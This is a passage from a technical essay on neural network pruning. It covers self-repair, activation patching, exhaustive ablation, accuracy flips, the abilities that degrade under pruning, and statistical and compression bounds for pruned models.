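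The usual measurements can't distinguish a backup head from a counterweight. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the margin. In one network, a second head is a backup that adds 1.5 only when the main head is missing. In another, the second head is a counterweight that always subtracts half of what the main head adds. Removing the main head lowers the margin by only 1.5 in both networks, because the second head's contribution rises by 1.5.

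| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the intact network | 3 | 1.5 |
| Margin without the main head | 1.5 | 0 |
| Margin without the second head | 3 | 3 |
| Margin without either | 0 | 0 |

Removing the main head lowers the margin by 1.5 in both networks, so Rushing and Nanda's formula gives 1.5 of self-repair in both. The networks differ when the experimenter then removes the second head too. The margin falls by another 1.5 if that head is a backup, but doesn't change if it is a counterweight, because it has nothing left to offset.

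Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of deleting it. A dose λ of 1 keeps a neuron at its normal value, −1 sets it to its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 sets it to the midpoint. If a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false statement, a dose of 0 sets it to 3.

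On this scale, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3, so zero ablation is a case of what Li and Janson call spoofing. It inserts an exaggerated signal that the statement is false, and the amount of exaggeration varies between pairs of statements. Comparisons of self-repair under different ablation methods may therefore involve different doses.

For doses between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues model a later unit's contribution to the correct verdict as a straight line,

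E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons and γ is the strength of the connection. A negative γ makes the unit a counterweight. For one neuron in the Qwen model, the fitted line on true statements gives −2.94 at the normal dose and −1.78 at a dose of 0. The neuron opposes the correct verdict in both cases. Removing the main signal only makes it oppose the verdict less, but a deletion experiment would record this as 1.16 of compensation.

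Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance in each model. However, Ahmad and colleagues concede in an appendix that joining neighbouring measurements predicted them better. The results show a smooth response, which is evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't establish that the response is linear. A backup that takes over gradually would also produce a smooth response.

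The task with the names allows a more direct comparison of the two accounts. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of GPT-2 small's name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the line, all with a negative γ. The largest response by far came from a head that other researchers had already identified as suppressing the predicted word, which fits the idea of a counterweight. But a negative γ means only that a head's contribution rises as the main signal falls, which is also true of a backup.

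The evidence here favours real backups, at least in part. A pure counterweight's contribution can rise to zero but no further. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together already contributed +0.57 directly to the margin in the intact network, and +1.68 without the name movers. In the experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one backup's effect grew from +0.05 to +0.31, and another changed from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The constant term in Ahmad and colleagues' equation allows a contribution to cross zero, so the equation can describe these heads, but the interpretation of the compensation as nothing more than released opposition doesn't fit them.

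The label "backup" is also doubtful for some of the eight heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that behave like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. These three seem to contribute independently instead of standing in for other heads.

The dispute also matters for prediction. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to compare the direction in which the main neurons write with the directions that later units read. This alignment predicted which units would respond most strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It doesn't predict whether a unit will oppose the main signal or pass it on. It also correlates about as well with the size of a unit's effect in the undisturbed network, so it may mostly identify influential units.

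### Interactions in activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In the task with the names, one run uses a normal prompt and the other uses an altered prompt with three different names, so the network has no repeated name to use. An experimenter can copy a head's activation from the altered run into the normal run and measure how much the margin falls, or copy it the other way and measure how much the margin recovers.

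The two experiments can give very different results. For one of the name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that putting the altered value into the normal run lowered its result by only 0.294, while putting the normal value into the altered run raised its result by 2.575. This head ranks first of 144 in the restoring experiment and twelfth in the other. The difference of −2.281 is an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. The duplicates follow the same pattern, since removing a changes nothing if b is present, but restoring a adds 1 if b is missing.

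Other heads show the reverse pattern. Nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position all rank in the top 26 when the experimenter corrupts them in a normal run. When the experimenter instead restores them one at a time to the altered run, eight of the nine drop out of the top 26. Restoring one head does almost nothing because the heads that use its output still lack the other inputs they need. Neither experiment is correct in general, because corrupting misses parts that have substitutes and restoring misses parts that work only in combination.

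The two rankings disagree less when the two prompts are nearly identical. Their correlation was 0.996 for a task in which the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the task with the names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a case that resembles the cancelling parts. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit for the names lowered the margin by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so removing the other 118 heads as well undid some of the damage. Those 118 heads were useful while the circuit was intact, since ablating them alone lowered the margin by 1.44, but they pushed the network toward the wrong name once the circuit was removed.

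Patching and ablation can disagree even when no part compensates for a change in another, as Khemais proves for additive networks. Suppose the answer depends on the sign of the sum of two parts' outputs, and neither part affects the other. Each part outputs −1 on one input and +2 on another. On the first input, the sum is −2. Zeroing either part leaves −1 and the same answer, so both look dispensable under ablation. Replacing either part's output with its +2 from the other input gives +1 and reverses the answer, so both look decisive under patching.

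*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a part can matter even if patching it fails, and that a successful patch doesn't rule out other causes. It recommends combining patching with ablation and tests on new examples.

### Testing every subset of a group

With a small enough group of parts, researchers can test every combination. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, testing all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group. Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, using a language model that answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change and whether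 removing different ones would work as well.

Yavuz's first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The combined effect of the selected neurons was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects, and the effects carried over to rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, he had found neurons that matter for naming capitals.

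But when he replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations typically had a size of about 2.5 and differed from their average by only about 0.12. The network depends on that nearly constant signal, and the neurons don't appear to carry anything specific to the question. If they were deleted, adding a constant could repair much of the damage, as with the unit that always outputs about 10.

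The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those produced by the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the network prefer the answer to the first step in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

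Changing the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model, and for some other questions one neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the network's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

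Two separate subsets that can each change the answer are not necessarily duplicates. If the network favors "Scar" by only a small margin, disturbing any one of several contributions may be enough to change the answer. If the subsets were duplicates, removing either one alone would leave the answer unchanged. These results show that more than one subset can change an answer, but they don't show that the network has a backup copy of either one.

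The second experiment also limits what one can conclude about zero ablation. For a separate group of neurons that Yavuz had selected by zeroing, replacing their activations with those from another question did about as much damage as setting them to zero. The two replacements have different effects when a neuron outputs nearly the same value on every input, but can have similar effects when its output depends on the question.

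### The cost of testing every combination

Each part can be present or absent, so n parts have 2ⁿ subsets, and each additional part doubles the number of tests. At 100 tests a second, testing every subset takes 41 seconds for 12 parts, about four months for 30 parts and nearly 350 years for 40 parts. Goodfire's group of 18 neurons has 262,144 subsets, which is feasible to test. The heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have more than 10⁴⁶ subsets, which is far too many to test.

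Exhaustive testing isn't always necessary. In Yavuz's experiment with the capitals, the individual effects of the neurons added up so well that 12 measurements would have predicted nearly all 4,096 results. An experimenter can't assume this in advance, however, and partial searches have particular blind spots:

- Testing every pair misses larger groups of duplicates. If a network outputs min(1, a + b + c) and each part outputs 1, any one or two of them can go without loss, and only removing all three shows that they matter.
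- Removing parts one after another, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did, copes with duplicates, because once a is gone the next test shows that b has to stay. It fails with the +3 and −3, since neither can go first, and it would keep both.
- Choosing candidates by their individual effects can exclude the parts that matter only in combination. Yavuz acknowledges this limit of his own selection, so testing all 4,096 subsets says nothing about neurons that never entered the group.
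- Conditional Co-Ablation needs only two tests per candidate, plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads. It would miss a second line of backups that respond only after the first has gone as well.
- Estimating Shapley values from a random sample of orders covers combinations of every size, but averages them. A failure that occurs only when ten particular parts are missing has little influence on the result.

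An optimizer can also search deliberately for the most harmful combination, an approach known as adversarial ablation, but it may not find it.

How much these gaps matter depends on the claim. An engineer who has already chosen which parts to remove needs to test only that combination, because it is the only one she will use. The number of possible combinations becomes a problem if she wants the smallest network that still works, or if she tests parts separately and then deletes them together. A researcher who claims that a part is unused has more to test. In a network of n parts, the claim covers all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the other parts, and removing the part once tests only one of them.

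## What an unchanged benchmark score leaves out

An engineer who tests exactly the combination of parts she plans to remove still has to decide what to measure. Most engineers use accuracy, the share of test questions the network answers correctly. Suppose a network gets 600 of 1,000 questions right both before and after pruning.

| | Right after pruning | Wrong after pruning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
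| Right before pruning | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Wrong before pruning | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 60% both times, so the loss gap is zero if accuracy is the metric. But 50 answers are newly wrong and 50 are newly right, so 10% of the answers have changed in correctness.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. They mainly studied quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, but also found flips after pruning. They used Wanda to remove more and more weights from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in more than 50 subjects. Accuracy barely changed, while the number of flips rose steadily.

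Damage to a model can correct about as many answers as it spoils, even though a question with four options has only one right answer. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model is usually less confident when it is wrong, so a small disturbance changes its wrong answers more often. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, one form of quantization changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with 500 of each would lose 25 right answers and change 66 wrong ones, about 22 of which would become right by chance.

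A model that started with 800 right answers would lose 40 of them and gain only about 9 new ones. The net loss can be smaller in practice, because a model's second choice is right more often than a random guess. Still, the average score is more likely to stay the same on a difficult test, where the model has many wrong answers that could become right.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text, can also stay the same when individual predictions change. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct next word, so lower is better. If a model gives each of two correct words a probability of 0.5, its perplexity on them is 2. If pruning lowers one probability to 0.25 and raises the other to 1, the perplexity is still 2.

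Counting flips avoids this problem because it compares the pruned network with the original, as KL divergence does. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely matches the model's intended use. Their evidence that flips matter in other cases is that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals in 80 two-part conversations graded by GPT-4.

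### Which examples change

Some flips come from a network's random starting weights and would occur without any pruning. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, reduced this problem by training 30 networks at each sparsity. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied magnitude pruning gradually during training. They call an image a pruning-identified exemplar if the most common label among the 30 pruned networks differs from that among the 30 unpruned ones.

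| | Accuracy | Categories with a significant relative change | Exemplars (share of test images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 3.6% |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 4.4% |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 6.1% |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 10.3% |
| Unpruned, weights stored in 16 bits instead of 32 | 76.65% | 58 | 4.0% |

The effect of 30% pruning is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between networks. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 categories would pass it by chance. Storing the weights in 16 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but produced more exemplars than 30% pruning did. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the effect is much larger, and the categories that lost accuracy lost far more on average than the others gained.

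Damage is concentrated on exemplars partly by definition, because the majority's answer can become right or wrong only on images where it changes. But the exemplars also tended to be difficult images, and even unpruned networks labelled only 39.8% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged that 43.6% of the exemplars required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of other images. They also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of exemplars and 8.9% of the others. Some of the apparent damage is therefore just a changed answer on images that had no clearly correct label.

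In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) looked for such examples in text. They trained 30 networks for each combination of two designs, four datasets, eight pruning methods and five sparsities. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they pruned BERT, an early transformer, for this task using the method that best preserved accuracy overall, these examples made up 3% of the test data at 20% sparsity, 5% at 50%, 13% at 90% and 28% at 99%. They tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words than other examples.

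Tropeano and colleagues also conclude that pruning does most harm to the examples that "matter the most", because exemplars made up 80% to 100% of the most influential training examples in some of their BERT tests. This conclusion seems too strong. They measure influence by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the right label during training, so the examples they count as most influential are those that are difficult for the network. The result looks more like further evidence that pruning changes the answers to difficult examples.

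A task's difficulty doesn't always predict how much pruning will reduce accuracy on it. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned four Qwen models and then fine-tuned them to control household devices. The unpruned models did about equally well on simple commands, such as turning off a light, and on impossible ones, which they should reject. Pruning reduced accuracy faster on the simple commands.

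The reason may be that the pruned models had started to refuse too often. The unpruned Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the commands it could have carried out. After Zhang and colleagues removed half of it with FLAP, it refused 80.8%. The pruned model correctly took no action on 99.9% of impossible commands, so a test of those commands alone would have made it look almost perfect.

### Which abilities deteriorate first

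By 2023, several studies had reported, mainly on the basis of perplexity, that language models could lose 50% to 60% of their weights with almost no harm. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Compressing LLMs* using LLM-KICK, a collection of existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, summarizing and conversation. They pruned the Vicuna chatbots, which are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, by magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT, without retraining. They counted a pruned model as matching the original if its performance fell by no more than 5%.

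| Test | Approximate sparsity up to which pruned models matched the original |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts (FreebaseQA) | 20–25% |
| Open-ended conversation | 25% |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 20–40% |
| Answering trivia questions from supplied documents | 40% (7 billion parameters), 50% (13 billion) |

The models failed the test of factual recall at 30% to 35% sparsity, but their perplexity did not change significantly until 45% to 60%.

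The contrast between the first and last rows suggests that pruning damages facts stored in the weights before it damages the ability to use information in the prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports the same order in Meta's OPT and LLaMA models. Jaiswal and colleagues also found that pruned models summarized news stories well, but did worse on longer ones. MMLU accuracy fell less abruptly than factual recall, which they think is because choosing an answer is easier than producing one.

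Whether pruning a large model is worthwhile can also depend on the test. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found that models pruned from a larger size predicted text better than unpruned models of similar size. But when Jaiswal and colleagues pruned the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna to 7 billion parameters, it scored at most 46.3% on MMLU, while the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version scored 46.7%.

Losses were much larger in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) tested it after magnitude pruning had zeroed four of every eight consecutive weights in the pruned layers, for a total sparsity of about 43%. Accuracy fell from 50.56% to 1.33% on FreebaseQA, which tests factual recall, and from 77.38% to 36.29% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Their own method, in which another language model decides how much to prune each layer, kept 25.16% and 56.67% at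 similar sparsity, which is still a loss of half the original score on FreebaseQA.

Mathematical reasoning can deteriorate even faster. In tests of Qwen3-8B-Base without retraining, *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.64% to 28.05% at 70% sparsity and to nearly zero beyond that. Factual recall declined more gradually. In one example at 70% sparsity, the model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step. At 95%, it repeated pieces of the question.

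One likely reason is that errors accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of problems without an error. If pruning lowers its accuracy on each step to 90%, it completes only about 35%. A multiple-choice question about language understanding may require just one step.

Pruned models can also fail at some individual steps because they have lost basic arithmetic. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that removed single layers from Qwen and Llama models. Without certain layers, the models failed at calculations as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, and their scores on GSM8K and a programming test dropped sharply. Their summaries of news articles declined much less, except when removing a layer made their output degenerate on every task.

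Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can fail by never ending their reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The table shows the percentage of its answers that were correct, then the percentage in which it never stopped reasoning. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and its figures are based on only about 27 answers.

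| Sparsity | AIME 2025 | Coding problems | Harder problems in MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 / 9 | 81 / 3 | 89 / 3 |
| 50% | 56 / 24 | 38 / 38 | 68 / 19 |
| 60% | 6 / 83 | 0 / 100 | 20 / 72 |

The pruned models increasingly fell into loops. At 70% sparsity, the chance of going from making progress to looping was roughly three to six times as high as in the unpruned model. At 60%, most of the failures in the table were unfinished answers, so a score that counts only correct answers would not show how the model fails.

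Pruning can also make a model less efficient while its accuracy hardly changes. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K, but the average length of its reasoning rose from 386 to 799 tokens. On such problems, the longer reasoning would offset some or all of the computation saved by pruning. The same model lost 14.0 points on AIME.

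Lighter pruning may not harm reasoning. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that models with 10% or 20% of their individual weights removed often matched or surpassed the originals on mathematics and science questions. The paper's examples of the pruned models' reasoning also showed no clear damage. These results are compatible with the collapses at 60% and 70% pruning, but the harm to reasoning seen there should not be generalized to all pruning.

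### How much of a language model is unused?

These losses matter to a dispute over how much spare capacity language models have. One side argues that a well-trained model has few unused parameters, because there is always more to learn from text and long enough training will put spare parameters to use, even if only to memorize more facts. On this view, researchers who report highly prunable models used undertrained ones or tolerated too much damage. The other side cites evidence that larger models compress better, including theoretical bounds that link how far a network can be compressed to its performance on new data.

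Some claims of successful pruning rest on a low standard. *GRASPrune* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes half the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B and describes the remaining accuracy as "competitive". The model's average over five benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 46.5%, and its perplexity rose from 5.49 to 12.18. Guessing would score about 35% on these benchmarks, so the pruned model kept about a third of the original's advantage over guessing. Its accuracy was competitive with that of other pruning methods, which scored 38.5% to 44.5%, but the result doesn't show that half the model was unused.

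The evidence on training is mostly indirect. *GPTailor* (2025) prunes a model by combining layers from several fine-tuned versions of it. This preserved 92.2% of Llama-2-7B's performance but less of that of Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size. Llama 3 was trained on about seven times as much data, and *GPTailor* attributes its lower compressibility to fuller use of its parameters. But Llama 3 also has a different design and a larger vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

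Two other experiments separate the effect of training more cleanly, though neither involved pruning:

- *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes adding random noise of a fixed size to a model's weights at different stages of training. The more tokens the model had trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Eventually, further training made the disturbed model worse even though the undisturbed one was still improving.
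- *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that quantization does more damage to models with more training tokens and less damage to larger models. The proposed explanation is that weights still fluctuate widely early in training, so the model has to tolerate small changes to them. Later they settle into a narrow range, and quantization can push them out of it.

The quantization result suggests that both sides could be right. If a large and a small model train on the same text, the large one sees fewer tokens per parameter, so it may compress better because it is less fully trained. The LLaMA models fit this pattern. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* gives 77 training tokens per parameter for the 13-billion-parameter version and 42 for the 33-billion-parameter one. Wanda is known to work better on larger LLaMA models, and their lighter training may be part of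 the reason, along with their size. In the smart-home tests, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit in increasing model size from 4 to 9 billion parameters.

None of these experiments ran the best test, which would be to save copies of one model at different stages of training, prune each to the same sparsity and compare the loss gaps. Noise and quantization change nearly every weight a little, while pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a model could become more sensitive to noise and quantization without becoming equally sensitive to pruning. The evidence suggests that longer training leaves less to remove, but it doesn't show how much less.

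Failure to prune a model also doesn't prove that it uses its parameters efficiently, since it might need every weight but only a rough value for each. In LLM-KICK, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna stayed within the 5% tolerance on MMLU with 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16, which cuts storage by three quarters. Pruning stayed within that tolerance only up to about 40% sparsity. Much of the excess was evidently in the precision of the weights rather than their number.

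Which parameters are unused also depends on the task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contains many groups of neurons called experts and uses only a few for each token. Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of its experts, which reduced the model from 35 billion to about 12.5 billion parameters, and found no significant loss on smart-home commands. The removed experts may still be essential for translation or chemistry.

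### What to report after pruning

An engineer can report changes to individual answers with little extra work, since she already has the answers from before and after pruning. She should count newly right and newly wrong answers separately, because the difference between the two counts gives only the change in accuracy. If she can train several unpruned networks, the disagreements among them show how many changes to expect without pruning. For a language model, she also needs tests that require it to recall facts or write out a complete solution. On these tests, she should record unfinished answers, wrongful refusals and output length.

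The test data should include inputs that differ from those in training. Hooker and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. In relative terms, the networks with 90% of their weights removed were about 5% less accurate than the unpruned ones on ordinary photographs, 40% less accurate on those with shot noise (random speckling), and about 8% less accurate on those with changed brightness. Testing only one corruption would therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of the others.

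Anyone who plans to train the pruned model further should also test it after that training. The collapse in mathematics reported in *Hidden in Plain Sight* happened without retraining, so it doesn't show that the ability can't be recovered. The smart-home models, however, still refused most valid commands after fine-tuning.

Relying on benchmark scores alone can also lead researchers to stop training too early. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) tracks two models as a pruning method trains on more text, with 20% of each model removed. Benchmark accuracy levelled off after about 10 million tokens, but perplexity continued to improve up to 60 million.

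## What data can justify

Engineers measure every metric on a sample, so a network that loses no accuracy on 10,000 test questions might still lose some on the questions its users ask. To support a claim about one mask on one network, they need a sample of test examples, but to support a claim about a rule for choosing masks, they need a sample of trained networks, which is much harder to get.

### The margin for one mask

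Suppose the engineer fixes a mask, then runs the full and pruned networks on n = 10,000 held-out examples drawn independently from the distribution she cares about. For each example, let d be 1 if only the full network is right, −1 if only the pruned network is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is the observed drop in accuracy, and the expected value of d is the true drop.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent numbers is likely to fall from its expected value. For numbers between −1 and 1, the chance that the true drop exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most

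exp(−2nt²/2²) = exp(−nt²/2).

Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = √(2 ln 20 / n) = √(5.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.024.

At 95% confidence, the true drop is at most about 2.4 percentage points larger than the observed drop. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, so testing a network with a billion weights takes no more examples than testing one with a thousand.

This calculation requires a mask that doesn't depend on the test examples. If the engineer tries 1,000 masks on them and keeps the best, the winner may owe part of its score to luck. The chance that the test flatters at least one of N masks by t or more is at most N times the chance for a single mask, so the margin becomes

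t = √(2 ln(20N) / n).

For 1,000 masks, the margin is about 4.5 points. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N, the number of masks, but there are so many possible masks that even the logarithm is very large. A network with a million weights has about e^325,000 masks that keep exactly 10% of them, so the natural logarithm of N is about 325,000 nats.

| How the engineer chose the mask | ln N | Margin with 10,000 examples |
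|---|---|---|
| Without using the test examples | 0 | 2.4 points |
| Best of 1,000 masks tried on the test examples | 6.9 | 4.5 points |
| Any mask that keeps 10% of a million weights, chosen with the test examples | 325,000 | 806 points |

Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the last margin is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. Reducing it to 2.4 points would take about 1.1 billion examples. The mask may still be good, but this calculation can't show it. Counting every possible mask is also pessimistic, and using the mutual information between the mask and the data instead can give a much smaller figure.

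A simpler solution is for the engineer to test her chosen mask on 10,000 examples that she didn't use in the search. The mask is fixed before she uses those examples, so N is 1 and the margin is 2.4 points again, however she searched. If she has only 10,000 examples in all, she can use half to compare her 1,000 masks and half to test the winner, which gives a margin of 3.5 points instead of 4.5. She can use the test examples this way only once, because if the result is disappointing and she chooses another mask, those examples have become part of the search.

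Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two networks disagree on almost every example. Pruned networks usually disagree with the original much less often, so counting the answers that change between right and wrong also narrows the margin of error. If 5% of the answers are newly wrong and 5% newly right, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about half a percentage point with 10,000 examples.

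None of these margins covers a change in the kind of input, such as photographs taken in fog when the test photographs were clear. They also hold only if the examples are independent. Ten questions about the same paragraph may provide little more evidence than one, because a model that answers one incorrectly may answer them all incorrectly.

### A rule needs new training runs

Testing one mask on 10,000 examples can show that the rule used to choose it worked on one network. A million examples would measure the loss gap more precisely, but the sample size for judging the rule is the number of training runs, which would still be one. To learn how often the rule works, a researcher has to train new networks, apply the rule to each without adjusting it, and count how often the loss gap stays within the tolerance.

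If the rule succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of k successes in k runs is pᵏ. The 95% lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/k), the value at which this chance equals 0.05.

| Successes in a row | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 in 5 | 55% |
| 10 in 10 | 74% |
| 30 in 30 | 90% |
| 59 in 59 | 95% |

At 95% confidence, five successes in five runs are compatible with a rule that fails on nearly half of all networks. With four successes in five, the lower bound on the success rate is only 34%. Showing a success rate of at least 95% takes 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs with one failure.

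Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each sparsity, so an experiment of the necessary size is feasible for image classifiers. It is less feasible for large language models. Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter network on 200 billion tokens, so 59 such runs would take 11.8 trillion tokens.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so each needs its own random starting weights and random order of training examples. If a researcher fine-tunes one pretrained model 59 times, all 59 results may depend on a peculiarity of that model, and she learns little about how the rule would do on another. She also has to settle the rule before the first run and report every run. If she changes the rule after a failure, the runs up to that point become part of the search, just as test examples do when someone uses them to choose a mask.

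The bound also applies only to the population from which the runs come. Fifty-nine successes on ResNets trained to recognize photographs provide no statistical guarantee for transformers trained on text. Suppose a researcher tests a rule on five architectures, with 12 runs of each, and it succeeds all 60 times. For a claim about a new architecture, the sample size is 5 rather than 60, so the lower bound is 55%. Even that is generous, because researchers choose architectures for their popularity or convenience, not at random. The same applies to tasks. A claim about architectures or tasks outside the sample has to be supported by an explanation of why the rule works, or by further tests.

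An engineer who prunes a finished network often doesn't need any of this, because she can apply the rule, test the resulting mask on fresh examples, and discard it if it fails. The rule's success rate matters when a failure is discovered too late. For example, the developer of the plant app who deletes weights before training finds out whether she chose well only after she has paid for the training.

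### Guarantees from compression

A guarantee doesn't always require held-out data. If someone can describe a network in far fewer bits than its training data would take to memorize, its results on those data are informative about new data too. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a classic bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

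true loss ≤ training loss + B √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where B is the range of the loss and n is the number of independent training examples. P(h) is a weight that the researcher assigns to the network h before seeing the data, and the weights of all possible networks must add up to at most 1. If she divides the weight equally among N masks, and sets B to 2 and δ to 0.05, the formula gives the same margins as before.

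A researcher can give networks unequal weights P(h) by choosing a file format in advance and assigning a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ to any network whose compressed file takes C bits. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69C, so a smaller file gives a smaller margin. The file has to record the positions of the parameters left after pruning as well as their values.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea to LeNet-5, a network with 431,000 weights that they trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They pruned all but 1.5% of the weights and stored each remaining one in 4 bits, which brought the values to about 3.2 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). The whole file took 8.1 KiB, so recording which weights survived evidently took more space than recording their values.

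Zhou and colleagues then reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB. They could do this because the network tolerated small random changes to its weights, so the exact values weren't necessary. For this size, the formula above would give a margin of 54 points. Using a tighter version, they showed with 95% confidence that the error rate on new digits was below 46%, compared with 90% for guessing.

Zhou and colleagues' bound was much looser on ImageNet. They pruned 67% of MobileNet, a small network, which then had an error rate of 40% on validation images. The bound on its error rate was 96.5%, only slightly better than the 99.9% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. A direct test on 10,000 fresh images would have estimated the true error rate to within about 1.2 points. They accept that such bounds are a poor way to measure error, and offer theirs as evidence that compressibility is related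 to why networks generalize.

Better compression has tightened the bounds since then. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports a bound of 11.55% for handwritten digits, from a network compressed to 0.38 KB, and 94.1% for ImageNet. Both bounds use a weighting chosen without looking at the data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a tighter ImageNet bound of 40.9%, also from a 2022 compression method.

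These guarantees cover the compressed network. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) points out that its guarantee doesn't extend to the original, because the two networks may agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere. That may not matter to an engineer who deploys the pruned network. But the bound doesn't limit the loss gap, which also depends on how well the original does on new data. The bound also doesn't help her choose a mask, since she can calculate it only after compressing the network.

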